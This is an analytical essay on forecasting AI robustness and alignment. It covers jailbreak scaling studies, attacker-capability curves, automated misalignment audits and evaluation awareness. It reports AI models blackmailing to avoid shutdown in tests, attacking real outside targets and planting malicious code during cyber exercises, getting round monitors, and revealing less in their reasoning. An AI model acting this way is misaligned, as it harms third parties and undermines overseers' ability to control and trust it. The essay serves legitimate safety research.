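Researchers can isolate the effect of size by training models of different sizes in the same way and attacking them all. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid lay testers to attack models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to break if they had been trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, but not if the team had prepared them in other ways. Howe and colleagues point out that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend.

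*HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) compared many more models and attacks and found that larger models within a family were not consistently more robust. Robustness differed widely between families, which again suggests that developers' training choices matter more than size.

Howe and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, carried out the most detailed study of model size. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Pythia is old and weak, but its developers trained every size on the same public data, so the models differ in little except size.

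Most of the tests used classification, because it makes clear whether an attack has worked. A model might decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or which of two words is longer. The researchers used only examples that the model first got right, then added a short string of text to try to change its answer. One attack chose this text at random, and two others searched for text that would mislead the model. With the Qwen models, the researchers also tested whether added text could make a model answer a harmful question it had refused.

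Among models without safety training, larger ones were sometimes more robust. On a film review task, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on a spam task, the same attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a word length task. Results for Qwen models were also mixed, as size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

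Larger Qwen models were consistently better at refusing harmful questions under attack. The Qwen models were the only ones in the study that their developer had already safety-trained, which the researchers think explains the difference. Ganguli and colleagues' result fits this explanation.

Howe's team put the classifiers through adversarial training, repeatedly attacking each model, adding the successful attacks to its training data and retraining it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds and examples to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

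The larger models also coped better with some attacks they had not trained on. During training, the team always put the misleading text at the end of the prompt. When they moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size helped only when the attack was similar to those used in training, and real attackers look for attacks that differ more.

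### Computing power for attack and defence

Attackers can spend more too. In every test, attacks worked more often as the researchers gave them more computing power, whether or not the model had received adversarial training. The team therefore measured how much an attacker has to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on training. For each size of model, the relationship had roughly this form:

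attacker's computing power ∝ (defender's computing power)^*s*

with *s* below 1. If *s* were 0.5, a developer who spent 100 times as much on adversarial training would force attackers to spend only ten times as much. Doubling both budgets therefore favours the attacker.

Larger models shifted this line in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers and one method of defence. The study also left out the separate classifiers and account bans that frontier companies use. Still, the result gives a forecaster a reason to expect size to help companies that keep paying for safety training, and little reason to expect it to help companies that don't.

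### Reward models of three sizes

A more recent test of model size produced an even less regular pattern. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. Reward models score other models' answers during training, so a chatbot can learn bad habits from their weaknesses. In three of the four attacks, the researchers edited a poor answer until it outscored a good one. In the fourth, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

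| Attack success rate | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's internals | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the most robust against all the editing attacks, while the largest was misled most often by the irrelevant sentence. Anyone who had tested only the two smaller models would have expected the largest to resist editing best. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three had received adversarial training, so the result fits Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone does not reliably improve robustness. The comparison is less controlled than the Pythia tests because the largest model comes from a different Llama release.

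The same paper shows how a weak attack can exaggerate the effect of a defence. It compares how well two versions of a search model withstand an attack that uses simple edits. One version had no adversarial training, and the other was trained against this same attack. A limited search for effective edits succeeded 72% of the time on the first version and 9% on the second, but a more thorough search succeeded 99.7% and 78% of the time. A tester with time for only the limited search would have thought the second version nearly secure.

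### Longer reasoning as a defence

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. If capable models resist attacks by recognising misuse, longer reasoning should help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Barak and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models generally succeeded less often when the models had more computing power for reasoning.

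Results from the 2025 agent competition were less encouraging. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference. These comparisons are useful because the underlying model stays the same. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to look for signs of an attack. If the model instead uses it to plan how to complete the task, it may just plan the attacker's task more carefully.

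In the follow-up contest, 30% of the replayed attacks worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering, and 35% worked on the version that doesn't. Some of the attacks came from people targeting the reasoning version, which should have raised the success rate against it, so the benefit of reasoning may be slightly larger than five points. But this is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways.

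Reasoning also gives attackers something to imitate. The most successful of the 27 strategies in that contest was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning, in which the model had already decided to comply. It worked 4.3% of the time. The organisers had turned reasoning off for most of the models, and they don't know whether the strategy would work as well with reasoning on.

### Attackers become more capable too

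All these comparisons consider the capability of the model under attack, and Panfilov and colleagues also considered the attacker's. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 target models with four automated methods, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, and scores on subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores on the natural sciences. More capable targets were harder to break, with the best success rate declining slowly until the target was about as capable as the strongest attacker, then falling quickly.

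The exceptions were Llama 2, in all three sizes, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which were far more robust than their capability would predict. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models lacked this advantage and were less robust than their capability and their predecessors' record would suggest.

To predict success from the gap between attacker and target, the team first converted each exam score *x* (as a fraction) to log odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The gap *δ* is the attacker's value minus the target's. Their typical fitted curve is

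success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73*δ*))

When the two are equally capable, *δ* is zero and the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. The team then assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. For that person, the formula gives these results:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

On this view, human testers will find each generation much harder to break than the last. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results on leading closed models, which supports this view. But an exam score is a crude measure of a human attacker's ability. Unlike the automated attackers in the study, people learn from one success and apply it to the next request. They can also use methods other than the four tested, and the researchers found that stronger methods work across wider capability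 gaps.

In Panfilov's study, the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variance in the best success rate when the four early Llama models were excluded, compared with about 10% in the agent competition. The figures differ partly because Panfilov's targets ranged from a tiny Llama model to o3, while the competition used mostly leading models. The narrower range is probably not the whole explanation, because if the relationship were linear, cutting the spread of capability to a third would lower the share only to about 35%. The competition also differed in that its attackers were people and many of its attacks hid instructions in an agent's materials.

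Panfilov's newest targets had also received newer safety training, which could explain some of the apparent effect of capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reported more generally that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. If capability does make models harder to jailbreak, the gain in robustness is real, but it isn't evidence that the company has improved its safeguards.

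The formula also implies that different people will see different trends. Someone with fixed skills, such as a hobbyist working by hand, would see success against a leading model fall from 30% to 11% as the model's score rose from 90% to 95%. An attacker who used an open-weight model scoring 85% against the 90% model, then switched to one scoring 92.5% against the 95% model, would succeed 17% of the time at first and 18% later. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones. A hobbyist could therefore correctly report that every generation is harder to break, even though attackers who keep updating their tools find it no harder.

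## Audits of misbehaviour that no user asked for

Many of the most hopeful reports about new models concern honesty and good conduct, which jailbreak tests don't measure. Conduct is also harder to test than ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that a capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave. A model that has never cheated may be honest, or it may never have had a reason to cheat.

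Developers now create the temptations by machine, in what they call automated auditing:

1. Researchers write a short description of a situation. In one, the model works as a shopping assistant on the dark web. In another, it faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people.
2. An auditing model acts out the situation with the model under test and tries to draw it into misbehaving.
3. A separate judge model reads the whole exchange and scores the target's conduct.
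4. Researchers repeat this over many situations and compare the scores of different models.

The scores are meant for comparing models. They don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because researchers choose the situations to provoke misbehaviour. Jan Leike of Anthropic, whose team relies on the scores, calls the method very imperfect but still the best measure of alignment the team has.

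### Falling scores in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's audits found Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, much more aligned than either, and Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, more aligned still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and Leike rates GPT-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5.

Leike credits simple, targeted training. In tests, many models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down, an example of what researchers call agentic misalignment. Anthropic responded with example answers to imitate, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model. Leike says that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero on Anthropic's tests.

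This is good evidence that a company can remove a known fault within months, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has written a scenario for. Leike also points out that making an evil version of Claude would be pretty easy. The trend therefore depends on what developers choose to train for, much as robustness depends on what they spend on safeguards.

He expects supervision to get harder, too. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand a model's output. Once models act in ways people can't follow, alignment work would be more like raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

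### Opposite verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5.

The institute asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, to see whether they would also try to plant malicious code in an outside open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code then reaches everyone who uses the project. Language models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks affected no real systems. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The last row below gives the institute's rates, as reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain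 attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The other rows come from OpenAI.

| Share of runs in which the model... | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
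| Did so under the default rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in the institute's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in the institute's simulations, though on a smaller set of tests.

OpenAI's planted target and the institute's simulations both involve hacking exercises, but the two models rank in opposite orders on them. OpenAI's target was in the equipment surrounding the exercise, while the institute's targets were outside software projects. OpenAI designed its test after one of its models exceeded its permitted limits in an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match the test, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Whatever Astra learned from that training seems to have carried over much better to one kind of forbidden target than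 to the other.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The institute names this as the main limitation of its test. A model that treats its environment as simulated has less reason to hold back. The attacks were still outside its assigned task.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. When the institute stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra had often asked for permission first, but the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as permission. A human user would presumably have said no, so the result is most relevant to agents that work unsupervised.

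OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, where Astra puts less incriminating information than Sol did, according to the system card. The drop could therefore be partly due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning. The office-work results are harder to explain this way, because they count the model's actions, such as unauthorised purchases.

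### Newer Claude models attack less

UK AISI had a particular reason to run such simulations. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases were off.

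To find out whether this was a freak event, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each model began with a note describing earlier failed attempts at the exercise. The team recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason they mainly gave in their written reasoning when they held back:

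| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
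| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Neither company improved steadily. Anthropic's misbehaviour rate jumped between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. OpenAI's rate rose twice.

The reasons in the last column make some of the low rates less reassuring. GPT-5.5 scored as well as Opus 5.5, but mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, and a more capable model with the same scruples might have carried it out. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains the rise in both families. Opus 4.8 also repeatedly ran out of context, so its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs.

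Anthropic ran its own replication after finding that its models had also broken into real systems during its cybersecurity tests. The exercise could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both organisations found that the newer models behaved better, but the rate fell by less than two-thirds in Anthropic's exercise and by more than 98% in the institute's. Anyone extrapolating the improvement first has to decide which exercise better resembles the situations future models will face.

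### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models also suspected more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher awareness in its successors. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make a measured improvement larger than the real one. If *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, then

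measured rate = *s* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that two versions of a model both misbehave in 20% of the runs they take to be real and 2% of the runs they recognise as tests. The old version recognises one audit run in ten as a test, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 18.2%. The new version recognises eight in ten, so its measured rate is 5.6%. Measured misbehaviour falls by more than two-thirds, although the new version would behave just as badly as the old one with a real customer.

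The same formula gives the level of test awareness needed to explain away the Claude results. On the most pessimistic assumption, the newer models are as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never do so when they suspect an alignment test. They would then have to suspect a test in about 63% of runs to produce the drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replication, and in about 98% to produce the drop from 60% to 1% in the institute's scenarios. At least some of the improvement in the institute's study is therefore real, unless the models recognised the test in almost every run.

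Models could recognise almost every test without the transcripts showing it, since they don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. When the institute's team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, it said a test of alignment 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the drop in misbehaviour to better alignment.

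A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that its own conduct is being tested. This may raise the measured rate, because attacking a pretend target seems harmless. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its measured rate of 32% may therefore be higher than its rate would be on a real network.

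However, such statements are poor evidence of what a model has worked out. In July, Anthropic said its own incidents happened largely because Claude mistook the real internet for part of a simulation. It based this explanation on Claude's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied on those statements. When its researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding task, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model seemed to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

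Leike offers two pieces of evidence that models' awareness of being tested played only a small part in the improvement of 2025. His team estimated its effect with white-box methods, which examine or alter what happens inside the model. They also traced much of the awareness in Opus 4.5 to one set of training data and removed that data. The final model was both much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If awareness had been suppressing misbehaviour, the less aware model should have misbehaved more.

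That is a good argument, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had trained two copies of Opus 4.5 that differed only in that data. A model changes in many ways before release, and other training could have improved its behaviour more than the loss of awareness worsened it. Leike is suitably modest in his conclusion. He thinks awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress, and he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

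The UK institute independently tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused tasks. None of the models could reliably tell the test records from records of real use, so it is less likely that they behaved well only because they were being tested. Souly and colleagues still list evaluation awareness among the study's limitations.

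### Do users confirm the audits?

Leike says that user impressions agree with his audits. Users are a useful check because they give models real work. If the 2025 scores had improved only because models had learned to recognise audits, users should have kept seeing the old behaviour. The agreement is therefore some evidence of improvement where users would notice a change, as with rigged software tests or false reports of finished work. Even there, the agreement is incomplete. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 oversold its work, although it had done best in Leike's comparison, and many users liked the GPT-4o update because it flattered them.

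Users and audits largely miss the same kinds of rarer, more serious misconduct. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models might break into outside systems. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Few customers would create those conditions in runs lasting 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, it found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Someone who had used Claude daily for years could easily have missed this behaviour too.

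Users also tend to judge a model's character by talking to it, which can mislead them because a model may say an action is harmful and still take it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the working notes that Mythos 5 had made during the July incident and added evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces of evidence added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Even when the notes included a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people.

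Automated judges can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Real use tells researchers more when somebody records it and checks what the model did. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model.

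## From past trends to forecasts

Very few forecasts about the robustness of AI systems have been checked against later results. The best example began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Three measured capability. The fourth measured robustness by counting how many small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection a system still labelled correctly after an attacker had subtly altered them to cause mistakes.

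These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Robustness was the only measure on which progress fell short of the forecast. The shortfall was small, and the result was within the forecasters' 90% range, whereas the results for MATH and MMLU were outside the ranges forecast for them. Even so, people have since cited the shortfall as a sign that safety improves more slowly than capability. By 2023 the best systems labelled about 71% of the altered photographs correctly, so they reached the level predicted for mid-2022 perhaps a year late. Matching human accuracy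 could take far longer. Researchers later estimated that this would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations with the best existing methods, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

All this concerns one image-recognition test, and the forecasts cover one year. An attack that changes pixels has little in common with one that persuades a chatbot to write malware, and the CIFAR-10 systems had no classifiers or account bans around them. The following year, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts. Nobody seems to have published scored forecasts, or the results of a prediction market, on how hard language models would be to jailbreak. A forecaster therefore can't look up whether people usually overestimate or underestimate progress on this.

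### Why capability forecasts are a poor guide

Forecasts of capability have a much fuller record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them. In August 2025 he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress even more. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

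Forecasters' bias depends on the kind of question, and the forecasts Todd scored concern capability, revenue and economic effects, so they don't show that forecasts about safety are too pessimistic as well. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias in predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but the predictions were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of relevant publications. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that published the same analysis, the difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, with economics a possible exception. Even capability forecasts aren't always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the results on five capability benchmarks.

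Robustness also differs from capability because attackers keep working on a model's safeguards after its release, whereas the problems in a mathematics benchmark stay fixed. If capability grows faster than people expect, attackers will have better AI tools than expected, and a jailbroken model will be able to do more harm.

Most capability forecasts also concern the best score that any system has reached so far, which hardly ever falls, but a company's next release can easily be less robust than its last. When Steinhardt reviewed his own forecasts, he found he had forgotten that a new system can be worse than its predecessor in some respect. The system that set the MATH record in 2023 had used much less mathematical text in its final training than the previous record holder. He guessed that this lowered its score by about one point, a loss that other improvements outweighed.

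### Extending two points

Todd attributes some of his errors to how he extended trends. He hadn't fully appreciated that, on the curve that benchmark scores were following, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who took this as a general lesson to think in multiples and applied it to jailbreaks would get a startling forecast.

The UK AI Security Institute's expert time for biological misuse rose from ten minutes on one system to seven hours on another released six months later, a 42-fold increase. If it rose 42-fold in each of the next two six-month periods, it would reach 7 × 42 × 42, or about 12,300 hours, a year after the second system's release. That would be about six years of full-time work for one expert.

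Two measurements can't tell us which kind of curve they belong to, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Assumption | Expert time one year later |
|---|---|
| Progress stops | 7 hours |
| The time grows by 6 hours 50 minutes every six months | about 21 hours |
| The time grows 42-fold every six months | about 12,300 hours |

Extending the last assumption backwards gives a time of 14 seconds for a system released six months before the first. That is barely long enough to paste in a prompt, so the time can't have been growing at that rate for long.

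The factor of 42 is itself very uncertain. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to about 1,600, so applying it twice gives a result between 8.5 hours and about 18 million hours.

Summaries can make the evidence sound more like a trend than it is. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that expert time rose "between model generations", which suggests successive models from one company. The UK AI Security Institute reports only that expert time is increasing for certain models and categories of harmful requests.

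For the 42-fold rate to continue, developers would have to find another improvement as large as the first every six months. That may be hard, because a company can add its first classifier only once. Attackers would also have to improve no faster than they did before. And no one could be allowed to publish a working attack on the newer systems, since a published attack made the ten-minute result possible.

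Later news about jailbreaks can't easily confirm or refute the forecast of 12,300 hours. Pliny announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, but the claims concerned subjects other than biology and didn't establish that one method worked across a wide range of biological requests.

The bug bounty on Fable 5, in which participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, offers little support. A 1,000-hour search would find none about 92% of the time if finding one took 12,300 hours on average, but it would also find none 37% of the time if the average were 1,000 hours. At the usual 95% level, the result rules out only averages below about 330 hours, and even that assumes the participants were as skilled as the institute's experts and attempted the same task.

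A fair test would repeat the institute's task on a later system, with experts of similar skill, the same access and the same definition of success. If the 12,300-hour forecast were right, the test would probably end without a jailbreak, because nobody is likely to pay for that many hours. But if the experts found no jailbreak in 300 hours, the 21-hour forecast would be very hard to defend.

A single trend line also hides differences between companies. In the July 2026 tests that FAR.AI described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers could break two models cheaply, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the two that withstood the attacks came from Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker who can choose between companies will favor the least secure model that is capable enough for the job.

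### What can bend the trend

The strength of safeguards depends heavily on investment, so the trend could flatten after a budget cut or steepen after a serious incident. Companies can also decide to make their models refuse less, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. Customers will keep pressing for this by complaining when harmless requests are blocked.

A new attack method can suddenly make models less robust, including those already on sale. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open-weight models to leading systems. Researchers cannot predict such a drop from a graph of past results. If they retested the old models with the new method, the whole trend line might shift and its slope might change.

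New uses of AI models can cause failures that older tests did not measure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A forecaster tracking how long it took to jailbreak each model would have had no reason to expect this.

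Such incidents can also interrupt the measurements forecasters rely on. The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most evaluation work only after tightening internet access, starting to monitor runs as they happened and reconsidering its test design. Results from before and after those changes may not be comparable.

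Open-weight releases matter because a patient attacker can wait for an open model. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

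Suppose a closed model takes seven hours to jailbreak, and six months later an equally capable open model takes 28 minutes, a fifteenth as long. The closed model's safeguards have delayed the attacker by six months. The example is rough because these figures come from different tests, but it shows how each new closed model could be harder to break than the last while any given level of capability stayed hard to misuse for only a few months.

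### Safer per conversation and safe enough

Boaz Barak of OpenAI claimed on the blog Windows on Theory that more capable models are also more aligned, and he drew a graph to illustrate this. He called the graph fake because it showed his intuitions, not data. One line shows how aligned models are, and a second, separated from it by a gap, shows how aligned they need to be. The horizontal axis shows capability on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies capability by the same amount.

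A reader asked about the scale of the vertical axis. On an ordinary scale, the graph would imply that developers can handle each multiplication of capability by adding a fixed amount of alignment, and the reader doubted that this would be enough. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the lines would be a ratio, and could be much larger than it looked. Barak replied that he had been deliberately vague, but that some version of a logarithmic scale might make sense, because the probability of error should fall by some factor with each tenfold increase in capability.

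An invented example shows how much the scale matters. Suppose that every tenfold increase in capability leads people to give models work that requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate, but that developers manage only a threefold cut:

| Capability | Actual failure rate | Tolerable failure rate | Actual ÷ tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 10× | 0.33% | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 100× | 0.11% | 0.01% | 11 |
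| 1,000× | 0.037% | 0.001% | 37 |

On an ordinary plot of the share of tasks without a failure, the two lines would seem to touch at the last row's values, 99.963% and 99.999%. A logarithmic plot of failure rates would show the gap widening at every step. Users could correctly report that failures had become 27 times rarer, even though failures were still 37 times too common for the work people were giving the models.

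Barak agreed that such a gap could do a lot of damage. He suggested that people could reduce it by limiting the use of AI where the stakes are high, or by investing more in safety, as the aviation industry did. He also described a future in which models stop trying to follow their instructions once they are capable enough, and hide this so well that nobody notices. The record before that point would look like steady improvement.

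Growth in use can outweigh better behaviour even if the stakes of each conversation stay the same. Suppose that a chatbot fails seriously in one conversation in 100,000, and that people hold ten million conversations with it every day. It fails 100 times a day. The next version fails half as often, but use grows tenfold, so it fails 500 times a day:

change in failures = change in failure rate × change in use = ½ × 10 = 5

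The failure rate would have had to fall tenfold just to keep the number of failures at 100. If each failure also did twice as much harm, perhaps because the new version could act on people's bank accounts, total harm would rise tenfold.

Individual users may not notice the increase. If ten times as many people use the chatbot, each as often as before, each person will see half as many failures. If the same people use it ten times as much, each will see five times as many. Someone choosing a chatbot should care mostly about the rate per conversation, but a government planning for the consequences needs to know the total number of failures.

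### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster who wants to predict the safety of the next model could proceed like this:

1. Choose one quantity and decide how to measure it. "Safer" is too vague. "The share of 500 fraud requests for which an automated attacker gets usable help within 20 tries" would do.
2. Start from adaptive tests that gave the same attacker the same budget on successive versions.
3. Make the range wide enough to include a reversal.
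4. Shift the range for known changes, such as a new classifier or a decision to refuse less.
5. Use informal reports for small adjustments, or to decide what to test next.
6. Write down the forecast and the reasons for it before the release, then check both afterwards.

The third step can start from past reversals. Franco's three Claude models and Mitra's four generations of Gemma provide five version-to-version comparisons. The attack success rate changed by factors of 0.47 and 3.0 for Claude, and 0.89, 1.8 and 0.36 for Gemma. Their geometric mean is 0.96, which is almost no change, but the factors vary widely. If the logarithms of such factors follow a bell curve, an 80% range for the next one is about 0.22 to 4.2, after allowing for the small sample. For a model on which attacks now succeed 4% of the time, the forecast for its successor would be between 0.9% and 17%.

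This is a crude starting point, since it rests on only two companies and Franco changed attackers before the last Claude test. A forecaster who knows that a company is adding strong new safeguards should move the range down. But the five steps don't support the idea that one improvement predicts another. Claude became more robust and then less robust, and Gemma became more robust, then less, then more again. The direction changed all three times it could have, which would happen one time in eight by chance.

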